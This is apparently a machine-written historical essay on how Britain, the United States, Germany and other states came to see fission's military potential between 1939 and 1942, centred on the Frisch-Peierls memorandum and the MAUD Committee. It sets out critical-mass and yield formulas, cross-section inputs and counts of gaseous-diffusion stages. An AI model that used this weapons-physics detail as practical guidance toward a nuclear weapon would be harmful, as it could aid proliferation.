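# How Governments Recognised the Military Potential of Nuclear Fission, 1939 to 1942

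## Fission and the stages of government recognition

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus when a neutron strikes it, which releases energy and more neutrons. The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in uranium in December 1938. Less than seven years later, the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with fission bombs. In the intervening years, physicists in Britain, the United States, Germany, the Soviet Union, France and Japan raised the idea of a uranium weapon with their governments, in some cases within four months of the discovery. Britain and the United States decided to build one in 1941 and 1942. The Soviet Union did so later, Germany and Japan never did, and France fell to the German army before its government faced the decision.

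Why some states moved quickly and others slowly is still in dispute. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the episode "something of a natural experiment", since all five major powers of the war attempted a bomb, and looks to it for hints about newer technologies such as artificial intelligence. The countries are hard to compare because they differed in money, uranium, physicists and military fortunes all at once. The comparison also depends heavily on exactly what their officials had understood, which takes some physics to follow.

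### Fission and the chain reaction

Hahn and Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found much lighter elements among the products. They sent the result to Lise Meitner, a physicist who had escaped Nazi persecution and was living in Sweden, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split. The news spread quickly. According to the chronology in the American Institute of Physics's *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*, Hahn and Strassmann published in January 1939, and Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on the 26th of that month. Because the result was in a journal, every government with a competent physics department could learn of it.

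If every atom in a kilogram of the right kind of uranium split, the energy released would equal that of about 20,000 tons of TNT. A single splitting nucleus is of no military interest, but it releases two or three neutrons. If enough of these split further nuclei, the process sustains itself, which physicists call a chain reaction. Fission became a matter for governments because of these neutrons, which groups in Paris and New York counted in March 1939 (the French group published first).

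The official American account of 1945, reproduced in Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, lists four things that can happen to a neutron. It can escape from the material, be captured by uranium without causing fission, be captured by an impurity, or cause fission. A chain reaction sustains itself only if fission yields more neutrons than the other three processes lose.

Natural uranium is poorly suited to sustaining a chain reaction because about 99.3% of it is uranium-238, which mostly slows neutrons down and then absorbs them. About 0.7% is uranium-235. The two are isotopes, forms of one element with the same chemistry and slightly different masses. Bohr argued in February 1939 that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, and experiments at Columbia University confirmed this a year later.

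Physicists express the chance of a reaction as a cross section, the effective target area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron, measured in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Uranium-235 has a much larger fission cross section for slow neutrons than for fast ones. The National Academy of Sciences (1941), in its report to the American government on a uranium bomb, put the figure for slow neutrons at about 400 barns. The modern figure for fast neutrons, those still moving at the speed at which fission released them, is about 1.2 barns.

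That difference is the basis of the nuclear reactor. A reactor can run on natural uranium if the uranium sits in lumps spread through a moderator, a light material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The slowed neutrons then split the scarce uranium-235 often enough to keep the reaction going. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons. Very pure graphite works, and so does heavy water, in which a heavier isotope replaces ordinary hydrogen.

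Size matters as well. Neutrons escape through the surface of a lump but cause fissions throughout its volume, so a larger lump loses a smaller share of them. The critical mass is the smallest amount in which the chain reaction keeps going. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, gives the formula for the critical radius of a bare sphere that physicists at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, used from 1943:

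$$r_c = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{3}} \cdot \frac{f}{n\sqrt{(\bar{\nu}-1)\,\sigma_F\,\sigma_T}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre, $\bar{\nu}$ the average number of neutrons from each fission, $\sigma_F$ the fission cross section, $\sigma_T$ a cross section covering every collision that absorbs or deflects a neutron, and $f$ a correction factor somewhat below one. The mass increases with the cube of the radius, so small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the mass. With modern values for uranium-235 the formula gives about 55 kilograms (a full computer simulation gives 46). Halving the fission cross section raises the result to about 240 kilograms. In 1940 nobody had measured that cross section on separated uranium-235, because nobody had more than a trace of it. As late as November 1941 the Academy's committee gave only a range of 2 to 100 kilograms, and it attributed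 the width of the range mainly to uncertainty in this cross section.

### Why a reactor is not a bomb

A reactor has to keep a chain reaction going, but a bomb has to complete most of its reaction before the heat blows it apart, and slow neutrons are useless for that. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), which two refugee physicists in Birmingham wrote for the British government, sets out the timing. A slowed neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to reach its next uranium nucleus. In that time the heated bomb expands enough to let the neutrons out, and the reaction stops after releasing about as much energy as an ordinary explosive. In nearly pure uranium-235, where fast neutrons can cause fission, a neutron reaches the next nucleus in a few billionths of a second.

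Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium, starting from one neutron, takes about eighty doublings. By the memorandum's figures, these would take more than five thousandths of a second with slow neutrons and about a fifth of a millionth of a second with fast ones.

A reactor needs tons of natural uranium and a moderator. A uranium bomb needs only kilograms of uranium-235 and no moderator, but the uranium-235 must first be separated from uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically indistinguishable, so a separation plant has to exploit the difference in their masses, which is just over one per cent. In 1940, hydrogen was the only element whose isotopes anyone had separated on a large scale, and their masses differ by a factor of two. Ord estimates that isotope separation took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

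Many physicists in 1939 conflated the two problems because the large cross sections were for slow neutrons, and the only chain reaction anyone could attempt with the available materials was a moderated one in natural uranium. They also took Bohr's reasoning about the isotopes, which was a strong argument against an explosion in natural uranium, as an argument against uranium bombs in general. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) recounts that Frisch still believed in February 1940 that Bohr had shown a bomb to be unrealisable, and that a few days later he asked Peierls what would happen with uranium-235 alone.

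It is less clear how widespread the confusion was. Ord writes that the American programme did not consider a fast-neutron uranium-235 bomb for two years, until the British explained it. But according to the official account reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Fermi told the US Navy in March 1939 that slow neutrons might produce a controlled reaction and fast ones an explosion, and by the summer of 1940 physicists commonly estimated the critical size of a uranium-235 bomb at 1 to 100 kilograms. Ord's claim is probably true of the programme as an organisation, but not of everyone in it. Even according to the official account, the bomb hardly appears in the records between the summer of 1940 and the autumn of 1941. The practical problem for officials was that a physicist asked whether uranium would explode could answer "no" and be right about the uranium he had in mind, without addressing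 whether a uranium-235 bomb was possible.

Plutonium again linked the problem of building a reactor to that of building a bomb. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron in a reactor, it decays in two steps into element 94, later named plutonium, which splits about as readily as uranium-235. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it from uranium by ordinary methods. Physicists in the United States, Germany and Britain each came close to this idea or reached it during 1940, and a team at Berkeley isolated the element early in 1941. After that, a state that funded reactor research was also funding the first half of a second route to a bomb, even if its officials did not realise it.

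### Three stages of recognition

The date when a government "knew" about the military potential of fission depends on which of three stages is meant, and these could be years apart. The first is awareness, when someone has told officials that fission might yield a weapon. The second is exploratory support, when the state pays for research. The third is commitment, when the state decides to build a bomb and assigns industrial resources to the job.

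In the United States, government awareness dates from 17 March 1939, when Fermi met naval officers. Exploratory support followed in October, when the Uranium Committee, an advisory body under Lyman Briggs, met and promised $6,000 for experiments. Commitment took at least two more years. The line between awareness and exploratory support is slightly unclear, however. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, writes that the Navy merely expressed interest and asked to be kept informed, but Reed (2020), in *Piles of piles*, adds that the officers contributed $1,500 to Fermi's research, which only just counts as exploratory support.

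Commitment is harder to date because a government may resolve to act and provide the resources at different times. In October 1941, President Roosevelt authorised Vannevar Bush, his chief organiser of war research, to look into the feasibility and cost of a bomb, and by Reed's account he approved the Academy's recommendations late that November. Ord counts major commitment only from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took over and the project received a top priority rating. Both dates are defensible, and the disagreement is more about what counts as commitment than about the facts. Ord's stricter standard also leaves Britain at a "moderate" level throughout. The British government set up its bomb project, under the cover name Tube Alloys, in November 1941, but the full-scale wartime plants were all in America.

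Soviet government support for uranium work was exploratory until August 1945. On 28 September 1942 the State Committee of Defence (1942) ordered the work to resume, and Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, dates Stalin's serious pursuit of a bomb from that autumn. But the order called for laboratory work and a report, due in April 1943, on whether a uranium bomb or uranium fuel was possible. Ord counts some 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, and says the programme expanded rapidly only after Hiroshima.

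An estimate counts as credible if a physicist gave officials a figure for the separated uranium-235 needed for a bomb, and that amount was small enough for an aircraft to carry. The figure did not have to be correct, and the first one, from Frisch and Peierls, was far too low.

| Country | First warning to officials | First official body | First credible bomb estimate | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
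| Britain | By March 1940 | April 1940 (later the MAUD Committee) | March 1940 | November 1941 |
| United States | March 1939 | October 1939 (Uranium Committee) | British report, summer 1941; American report, November 1941 | Late 1941 (resolve) to September 1942 (resources) |
| Germany | April 1939 | April 1939 (education ministry); September 1939 (Army Ordnance Office) | Spring 1942 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1940 | 1940 (Uranium Commission) | April 1941 | August 1945; research resumed September 1942 |
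| France | By March 1940 | None | None; a published figure of May 1939 ran to 44 tons | None; armistice June 1940 |
| Japan | 1940 | April 1941 (army project) | October 1940, feasibility only | None |

Several of these entries are less definite than they look in the table. Henry Tizard, the British defence scientist who received the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, already doubted that uranium had practical uses, so he had met the subject in some form before. The French date, March 1940, is when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris bought Norway's whole stock of heavy water with the help of the armaments ministry. For Japan, the Nuclear Museum records that an army general commissioned a study whose author, Tatsusaburo Suzuki, concluded in October 1940 that a bomb was possible.

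Vitaly Khlopin, writing to the Soviet military for the Radium Institute (1941), estimated that 0.5 to 5 kilograms of uranium-235 would be needed, but advised against acting on the estimate. He called practical use a more or less distant prospect and thought the energy would be more useful in aircraft engines than in explosives. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) cites an anonymous report to the German Army Ordnance Office that put the figure at 10 to 100 kilograms. Before that report, in December 1941, the army had decided to cut its funding and give up control of the project.

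The ranking of the countries depends on the column. Germany had an army research programme a month before the United States had a committee, and it never reached the last stage. Britain set up its committee after both and was the first to commit. An explanation that accounts for early warnings may therefore have nothing to say about commitment, and with only six countries more than one explanation can be made to fit. Five have serious support:

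- Governments waited for a credible estimate. While the critical mass might run to tons, caution was sensible, and Britain moved first because two physicists there were the first to calculate that it came to about a pound.
- Official handling set the pace. The same facts could prompt a decision in one office and sit in a file in another, and the usual example is Briggs, who received the British report of 1941 and did not show it to his own scientists.
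- Access to leaders mattered more than the quality of the physics. Scientists who could reach a minister or a president got money and scarce materials, as Joliot-Curie did in Paris, and those who could not had to wait.
- The expected length of the war decided the matter. A state at war had good reason to refuse resources to any weapon that would arrive after the fighting ended, and German officials applied roughly this test in the winter of 1941.
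- Fear of a rival moved governments that physics alone had not. Refugee scientists warned London and Washington of a German bomb, and Soviet spies reported to Moscow on the British and American work.

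## The Frisch–Peierls memorandum and the view that a credible estimate came first

A government cannot sensibly order a weapon when its physicists do not know whether it will weigh a kilogram or forty tonnes. Ord compares the position to an all-pay auction, in which bidders pay what they bid even if they lose. A state that spent half of what a bomb required would lose the money and have no bomb. As long as the cost was uncertain by orders of magnitude, it was reasonable for officials to hold back. On this view, they began to act when Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, gave them a credible estimate.

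The industrial effort needed to produce the uranium-235 for a bomb was the mass required multiplied by the effort of separating each kilogram. In 1939, the prevailing view was that both were discouragingly large.

### What physicists believed in 1939

Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie in Paris, published the first numerical critical mass on 1 May 1939. According to Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, it was about 40 metric tons of uranium oxide of natural composition for a bare sphere, or 12 metric tons inside a reflector (a shell that scatters escaping neutrons back in). Ord gives the figures as 44 and 13 tons (40 metric tons is 44 American short tons) and mistakenly describes them as estimates for uranium-235. It is less clear whether Perrin had in mind a chain reaction with fast or slowed neutrons. Reed calls the figure a fast-neutron critical mass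 in that paper, but had placed it in a discussion of slowed neutrons in *A reader Inquires* (2004).

Perrin had not estimated the size of a uranium-235 bomb in either case. Ord mistook the 40-tonne figure for such an estimate eight decades later, so an official in 1939 could easily have made the same mistake and concluded that a bomb would be too heavy for any aircraft to carry.

The other discouraging belief was that isotope separation was impractical. Bohr said in 1939 that it could never be done "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory". Ord compares this remark with the Manhattan Project, which at its peak took 0.4% of American GDP, 0.2% of the workforce and 0.02% of the land. When Bohr saw the scale of the project, he joked that he had been right. He had certainly foreseen that the cost would lie in separation. But without an estimate of the critical mass, nobody could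 say how large the factory had to be, since separating ten tonnes would require a much larger one than separating a kilogram.

The theory needed to supply that number was already in print. Perrin, Siegfried Flügge in Germany and Rudolf Peierls in Birmingham each wrote a paper on the conditions for a chain reaction that was published or received by a journal in May or June 1939. In *Rudolf Peierls' 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, Reed explains that Peierls worked out the critical radius for two extreme cases, one in which each fission barely replaces the neutron it uses and one in which it releases a great many. Uranium-235 falls about halfway between them. Reed put modern data into both solutions and averaged them, which gave a radius less than 5% above the value from standard diffusion theory and a mass about 14% above it.

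The Cambridge Philosophical Society published the paper in October 1939, so anyone with access to a library could then read a good formula for critical mass. Peierls had put no numbers into it because he had no reliable cross sections or neutron counts. Reed wonders whether Peierls would have published the paper if he had known the numbers.

### From a question to 600 grams

Otto Frisch came to Birmingham in the summer of 1939. According to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (Reed, 2025), Frisch asked Peierls around February 1940 what would happen if one had a large amount of pure uranium-235.

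Accounts differ on how much Peierls had already worked out. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* describes him coming to Frisch's office in February 1940 with an unsent manuscript and the opinion that a chain reaction would take tons of uranium and die out anyway. An unsent manuscript is hard to reconcile with Peierls's paper, which had been in print for four months. The Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick credits Peierls with realising in 1939 that a fast chain reaction in uranium-235 was possible, while Reed thinks Peierls did not consider a bomb of the pure isotope until Frisch raised it. On all of these accounts, February 1940 was the first time anyone put numbers for pure uranium-235 into the formula.

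In the technical half of the memorandum, Frisch and Peierls based their estimate on 2.3 neutrons per fission, a figure from two independent determinations, and a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre for the metal. They had no measurement of how uranium-235 behaves under fast neutrons, so they argued from theory that almost every collision would cause fission. They neglected scattering and assumed a fission cross section of 10⁻²³ square centimetres (10 barns).

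The number of atoms in a cubic centimetre follows from the density $\rho$, Avogadro's number $N_A$ and the atomic weight $A$:

$$n = \frac{\rho N_A}{A} = \frac{15 \times 6.02\times10^{23}}{235} \approx 3.8\times10^{22}$$

The mean free path, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus, is then

$$L = \frac{1}{n\sigma} = \frac{1}{3.8\times10^{22}\times10^{-23}} \approx 2.6\ \text{cm}$$

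Frisch and Peierls put the critical radius at 0.8 of this distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A sphere of that radius is roughly the size of a golf ball. It has a volume of about 39 cubic centimetres and so weighs about 580 grams, which they rounded to 600.

Frisch and Peierls did not explain the factor of 0.8, and Reed was still suggesting possible origins for it in *Comments on the Physics of the Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (2022). Each collision uses up one neutron and releases 2.3, so the reaction holds steady if one new neutron in 2.3, or about 43%, hits another nucleus before it escapes. This is roughly the fraction that does so in a sphere with a radius of 0.8 mean free paths. *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026), a paper from the University of Houston, gets the same factor by putting the stated assumptions directly into Peierls's approximate solution.

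### The error and its size

The modern value for the critical mass of uranium-235, about 46 kilograms, is some 77 times the memorandum's figure. The error came from the memorandum's fission cross-section of 10 barns, since the best value today is about 1.2. Mark Chadwick put the same inputs into the equation that Los Alamos used from 1943 and got 0.44 kilograms, so the formula was not the cause.

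Critical mass is very sensitive to this number. The critical radius is a fixed multiple of the mean free path, the mean free path is inversely proportional to the cross section, and the mass of a sphere goes up with the cube of its radius. So

$$M = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi\rho\, r_c^3 \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\rho^2\sigma^3}$$

and halving the cross section makes the mass eight times larger. (In the Los Alamos formula, where scattering counts separately, the factor is a little over four.)

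By the cube rule, a cross section eight times too large should have made the mass about 500 times too small. The actual error was much smaller because Frisch and Peierls's other assumptions made the mass too large. They underestimated the density of uranium metal, which is nearly 19 grams per cubic centimetre, and the number of neutrons released by fast fission of uranium-235, which is about 2.6. They also did not fully account for scattering, which helps the reaction by keeping neutrons inside the sphere longer. If they had corrected only the cross section, they would have arrived at about 300 kilograms.

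Later estimates moved around a good deal for the same reason. Mark Chadwick collected the inputs behind several of them:

| Estimate | Fission cross section (barns) | Neutrons per fission | Bare critical mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 10 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, "likely" | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| MAUD Committee, 1941, "pessimistic" | 1.5 | 2.5 | 43 |
| US National Academy, 1941, one worked case | 3 | 3 | 3.4 |
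| Los Alamos, April 1943 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 60 |
| Modern data | 1.24 | 2.57 | 46 |

Between the two British cases of 1941, the assumed fission cross section falls by a quarter and the number of neutrons released per fission falls by 0.5. Together with a lower figure for scattering, these changes raise the estimated critical mass almost fivefold.

Later papers disagree about whether 10 barns was a reasonable guess in 1940. Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, calls the result a gross underestimate but argues that the choice behind it was "not unreasonable at the time". The Houston paper is much harsher, accusing Frisch and Peierls of ignoring a large scattering cross section that physicists already knew and of inventing a fission cross section twenty times the known one.

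Mark Chadwick's account of the evidence helps to decide between them. He thinks the 10 barns probably came from an experiment in Paris, which had found 10 to 11 barns for fast neutrons on natural uranium. That figure was the total cross section, which covers collisions of every kind. But anyone who believed that nearly every collision with uranium-235 causes fission could use the total as the fission cross section.

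The contrary evidence came from Merle Tuve at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Tuve had measured a fission cross section of 0.003 barns in natural uranium, using neutrons with too little energy to split much uranium-238. Nearly all of the fission therefore had to come from the 0.7% of uranium-235, which implies a cross section of about 0.4 barns for the pure isotope. Niels Bohr and John Wheeler's 1939 paper on fission included Tuve's figure. Frisch and Peierls knew the paper, and Mark Chadwick finds it strange that they seem to have missed the figure. James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, noticed it and could still recall the page number three decades later. But he suspected that Tuve's value was too low, because it was far below the geometrical size of the nucleus, about 1.7 barns, which Bohr had expected to be an upper limit for fast neutrons.

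The Houston paper is right that 10 barns conflicted with published work, and the figure was also implausible by Bohr's rule. Pearson's defence still has some force, because the published measurement, 0.4 barns, was about three times too low. A more diligent search of the literature would have led Frisch and Peierls to the worse conclusion that a uranium bomb was out of the question. With 0.4 barns, their own method gives a critical mass of about nine tonnes, and even the later Los Alamos formula, which allows for scattering, gives roughly a tonne.

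### What they told the government

A low critical mass makes the rest of a bomb project look inexpensive. For separation, Frisch and Peierls proposed thermal diffusion, which the German chemist Klaus Clusius had helped to develop. A uranium gas sits between a hot wall and a cold wall, the lighter isotope gathers near the hot wall, and convection carries it upwards. They proposed pairs of concentric tubes 150 centimetres long and 2 millimetres apart, and expected the concentration of uranium-235 to differ by about 40% between the two ends of each pair. About 100,000 such tubes would yield 100 grams a day at 90% purity, and so would take ten days to produce the kilogram they thought suitable for a bomb.

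In the plain-language half of the memorandum, Frisch and Peierls told officials that they could not estimate the cost reliably but that it was "certainly not prohibitive". This was also badly wrong. Thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium all the way to weapons grade, according to Ord, and the Americans spent at least $870 million on the plants that made their uranium-235.

They did better on the explosion. The energy depends on how fast the neutrons multiply and how far the sphere can expand before the reaction stops. Their formula was

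$$E \approx 0.2\,M\,\frac{r^2}{\tau^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r}{r_0}}-1\right)$$

where $M$ is the mass, $r$ the radius, $r_0$ the critical radius and $\tau$ the time in which the neutrons multiply by about 2.7. For a sphere of 4.7 kilograms, with twice the critical radius and a $\tau$ of four billionths of a second, it gives 4 × 10²⁰ ergs, or about 10,000 tons of TNT.

Lestone and Rosen (2021), in *Comparison between historic nuclear explosion yield formulas*, found that the memorandum's formula has the same form as the equation Hans Bethe and Richard Feynman derived at Los Alamos in 1943, apart from the constant in front. They think nobody noticed the match for so long partly because many printed copies of the memorandum mistakenly extend the square root sign over the "−1". Some copies also print an energy a hundred times too large.

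Lestone and Rosen point out that the estimate of 10,000 tons is within a factor of about two of the yields of both bombs dropped on Japan. The agreement is partly luck, because a bare sphere of 4.7 kilograms is about a tenth of the true critical mass and would not have exploded.

The version for officials was also more optimistic than the technical one. It described a bomb with the energy of 1,000 tons of dynamite and mentioned a critical size of about one pound, and a reader would naturally connect the two figures. In the technical version, a 5-kilogram bomb is equivalent to several thousand tons of dynamite, but a 1-kilogram bomb yields about 500 times less, perhaps ten or twenty tons. The smaller bomb would still have been far more powerful than any other bomb of the time, but it would not have destroyed the centre of a city.

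Frisch and Peierls gave radiation nearly as much space as blast. They expected the radioactive debris to carry about a fifth of the explosion's energy and to radiate as strongly as a hundred tons of radium a day later. The drifting cloud would kill everyone in a strip several miles long. If only 1% of the material settled over a square mile, anyone entering the area would be in serious danger for days after the explosion. They recommended detection squads in sealed vehicles with lead plates.

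Frisch and Peierls then drew conclusions about strategy, though they said they were not competent to do so. They wrote that nothing could withstand such a weapon, and that it might be unsuitable "for use by this country" because the fallout would kill large numbers of civilians. Germany might already be building one, since all the theoretical data were public, and Clusius's whereabouts might indicate whether it was. No shelter would protect a population on a large scale, so they thought the most effective reply to a German bomb would be the threat to use a British one. Britain should therefore start production at once, even if it never meant to attack with the weapon. In his 2025 article, Reed reads this reasoning as anticipating mutually assured destruction.

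Frisch and Peierls argued that Britain could not wait until Germany had a bomb before starting work, because separating enough uranium would take several months even in the best case. That was still short enough to act on during a war, and they could estimate so short a time only because they believed the critical mass was about a pound.

Frisch and Peierls admitted only one uncertainty in the physics, the critical size, and wrote that a larger value would make the technical difficulties worse. They wanted a small amount of uranium-235 separated immediately, which would settle the question, and some experiments done in the meantime. They gave the memorandum to Mark Oliphant, the head of their department, who forwarded it to Tizard. The committee that became MAUD met in April.

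### Would the right number have worked?

The memorandum is the best evidence for the view that governments were waiting for an estimate. Physicists had been talking to the British government about uranium for some time, and the government had a committee working within weeks of receiving the memorandum's estimate. But the estimate was wrong by a factor of 77, and it is unclear whether the correct one would have had the same effect.

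At 100 grams a day, 46 kilograms takes fifteen months to separate. To separate it in ten days, the time needed for one kilogram, Britain would have needed 4.6 million tubes. A reflector reduces the required amount to a little under half, but even so, "several months" would no longer have been the best case for a first bomb, and it would have been harder to call the cost "certainly not prohibitive". Tizard was already sceptical and might easily have set such a paper aside.

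Later events suggest that support for the work did not depend on a low estimate of the critical mass. Before August 1940, Frisch and Ernest Titterton measured the fission cross section in Birmingham with neutrons too slow to split uranium-238, and got 2.3 barns. With that value, the memorandum's formula gives a critical mass of just under 50 kilograms, which by coincidence is close to the correct figure. British work continued anyway. According to the MAUD Committee's report, which Ptak (2008) reproduces in part, the committee's members had begun with "more skepticism than belief". They grew more convinced as the estimates rose. Nobody at Los Alamos proposed stopping in 1943, when the estimate was 60 kilograms.

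None of these cases is quite the right test, because by then each project had staff, money and momentum. The measurements requested in March 1940 would cost little. Frisch and Peierls could have made the same request with an estimate of 46 kilograms, which an aircraft could carry. That would probably still have led to a committee, though a less urgent one. An estimate of nine tonnes, the result from the best published data, almost certainly would not have. So the estimate had to be low enough to be worth checking, but it did not have to be accurate. This fits Ord's auction reasonably well, since a government paying only for the next measurement is not yet making the large bet.

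It is harder to separate the effect of the estimate from that of the memorandum's other claims. Tizard read about the pound of uranium in the same pages as the claims that Germany might be making a bomb and that only a British bomb could answer it. The memorandum is therefore also consistent with the view that fear of a rival moved governments, and the British case alone cannot settle which view is right.

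No state committed itself to building a bomb before it had a credible estimate, as the view predicts, although the French, German and American governments all paid for research without one. A figure alone was clearly not enough to bring about a commitment. American physicists commonly spoke of 1 to 100 kilograms by the summer of 1940, more than a year before their government resolved to build anything. In April 1941 Khlopin gave the Soviet military a figure as low as half a kilogram and advised against acting on it. Britain, too, committed itself well over a year after the memorandum. A credible estimate therefore looks like a necessary condition for commitment, though only three states ever committed, and it explains rather little about the timing.

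### Why others did not do the sum

The calculation takes four inputs and a page of algebra, and the relevant theory had been public since 1939. Equally able physicists in Berlin, Leipzig, New York and Paris could have done it.

Lack of data partly explains why physicists had not estimated the critical mass of pure uranium-235 earlier. With no measurements on the separated isotope, a careful physicist could decline to guess, as Peierls had done the year before. Few people saw any point in the question either, since it was academic to anyone who shared Bohr's view that separation was impractical. Frisch and Peierls had a reason to ask because they thought they knew of a practical method.

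The work governments had asked for also mattered. Smyth describes American work in June 1940 as measurements of nuclear constants and experiments on lattices of uranium and carbon, the work needed for a reactor. Heisenberg's reports to the German army, dated December 1939 and February 1940, were about obtaining energy from uranium. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, find that the reports clearly state that an explosion requires almost pure uranium-235. They also find enough theory scattered through the reports to derive a critical mass, but no derivation of one.

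Frisch and Peierls had no such assignment. Britain classed them as enemy aliens, and Mark Chadwick writes that officials let them work on nuclear physics because it seemed less sensitive than radar. They had time for a speculative question partly because the government did not expect it to matter.

Frisch and Peierls asked for secrecy in case a rumour set a German scientist "thinking along the right lines". They kept their result out of the journals that had carried Peierls's formula, so physicists elsewhere had to think of the question for themselves. This complicates the view that estimates came first, because whether and when a government got one depended on whom it employed, what it asked them to study and whether they could talk to one another.

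## Britain's MAUD Committee and the decision to build

British officials had heard about uranium almost a year before Frisch and Peierls wrote to them. In April 1939 two Nobel laureates, George Thomson and Lawrence Bragg, worried that Germany might get the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo. Their warning reached Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, who asked Tizard for an opinion. Tizard put the odds against a uranium bomb at 100,000 to 1. The government enquired about the ore but did not buy it, and asked Thomson in London and Mark Oliphant in Birmingham to do experiments. By February 1940 Thomson had failed to get a chain reaction in natural uranium and decided the work was not worth pursuing.

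The memorandum therefore arrived just as the official inquiry was running down. Oliphant took it to Tizard in March 1940, and Tizard passed it to Thomson, who discussed it with Oliphant and the Cambridge physicist John Cockcroft. On 10 April Thomson chaired a meeting at the Royal Society in London with Oliphant, Cockcroft, James Chadwick and Philip Moon. Patrick Blackett, Charles Ellis and the chemist Norman Haworth later joined the committee. Its name came from a telegram in which Niels Bohr, as German troops entered Denmark, asked Frisch to pass a message to "Maud Ray Kent". The recipients suspected a code for radium, but Maud Ray was a woman who had worked in Bohr's household and lived in Kent.

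According to HM Treasury's *Statements Relating to the Atomic Bomb* (1945), the committee had to report whether the chances of producing atomic bombs "during this war", and the bombs' military effect, justified diverting effort from other work.

At first Frisch and Peierls could not join the MAUD Committee, because security rules barred enemy aliens. A technical subcommittee admitted both in September 1940. The Ministry of Aircraft Production had taken charge in June 1940, and in March 1941 it split the MAUD Committee into a small policy committee, with one member from each laboratory, and a larger technical committee that included several refugees. The ministry could not employ enemy aliens itself, but the universities could, and much of the research staff joined the project as university employees.

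### The experiments

The committee needed to know how much uranium-235 a bomb required and whether anyone could separate that much. James Chadwick worked on the first question at Liverpool, where he had a cyclotron (a particle accelerator that could supply neutrons). He had, according to HM Treasury, thought of a fast-neutron bomb independently, and his laboratory had begun measuring cross sections early in 1940. Frisch and the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat worked with him. Norman Feather and Egon Bretscher made further measurements at Cambridge, partly because German bombing could easily stop the work in Liverpool. In Birmingham, Peierls and later Klaus Fuchs used the measurements to calculate critical masses and explosive yields.

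The Liverpool group had only natural uranium, so it had to infer the behaviour of the rare isotope uranium-235 from that. In the spring of 1941 American physicists had a microscopic sample of the isotope, and Chadwick sent them a list of the measurements he wanted. The results suggested a critical mass of about eight kilograms. HM Treasury later acknowledged that even then the committee knew the critical size only to within a factor of three.

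For separation, Liverpool tried the thermal diffusion that Frisch and Peierls had proposed and found it unpromising. Franz Simon, a refugee from Germany who worked at Oxford, preferred gaseous diffusion. A pump pushes uranium hexafluoride, a gas, against a barrier full of very fine holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and move slightly faster, so they get through slightly more often. The best possible gain from one pass is the square root of the ratio of the two molecular masses:

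$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{352}{349}} \approx 1.0043$$

Each pass therefore raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by less than half a per cent. Going from natural uranium to 99% purity means raising that ratio about 14,000 times, which takes

$$N = \frac{\ln 14{,}000}{\ln 1.0043} \approx 2{,}200$$

passes in succession, and more with any real barrier. The physics is simple, but the plant is enormous. In December 1940 Simon estimated that a factory making a kilogram a day would need 70,000 square metres of barrier, 40 acres of land, 60,000 kilowatts of power and 1,200 workers. He thought it would cost about £4 million and take 12 to 18 months to build. His group had tested its barriers, which were pieces of copper gauze, mostly with carbon dioxide and water vapour, because uranium hexafluoride was scarce and corrosive.

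Another project at Cambridge studied chain reactions in uranium and heavy water. Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, from Joliot-Curie's Paris group, had escaped from France in June 1940 with 165 litres of heavy water. By December they had strong evidence that a large enough mixture of the two materials would sustain a chain reaction. That month Bretscher and Feather wrote that element 94 (plutonium), which such a reactor would make, should permit "a super-explosive mass" with a smaller critical radius than uranium-235. Mark Chadwick, who traced their report in a Cambridge archive, dates it to 19 December 1940. The committee did not build on the idea. Fakley (1983), in *The British Mission*, attributes this partly to doubts about feasibility and partly to the resources that plutonium seemed to require. The British also did not know what the Berkeley group had already done.

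This work cost little, and the universities paid for all of it until government money arrived in September 1940. The ministry's contracts with the four main laboratories eventually came to about £12,000, and it also ordered £5,000 worth of uranium hexafluoride. Even with some salaries added, the government spent well under one per cent of the estimated price of a plant.

### What the committee estimated

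Thomson drafted the findings in June 1941, and his colleagues discussed them on 2 July. He authorised the final version on 15 July, although Reed notes that James Chadwick had written most of it. The committee covered bombs and reactors in separate reports. The four-page typed *Report by M.A.U.D. Committee* (1941) on power from uranium treated reactors as a promising source of heat and radioactive materials, but not one to develop during the war.

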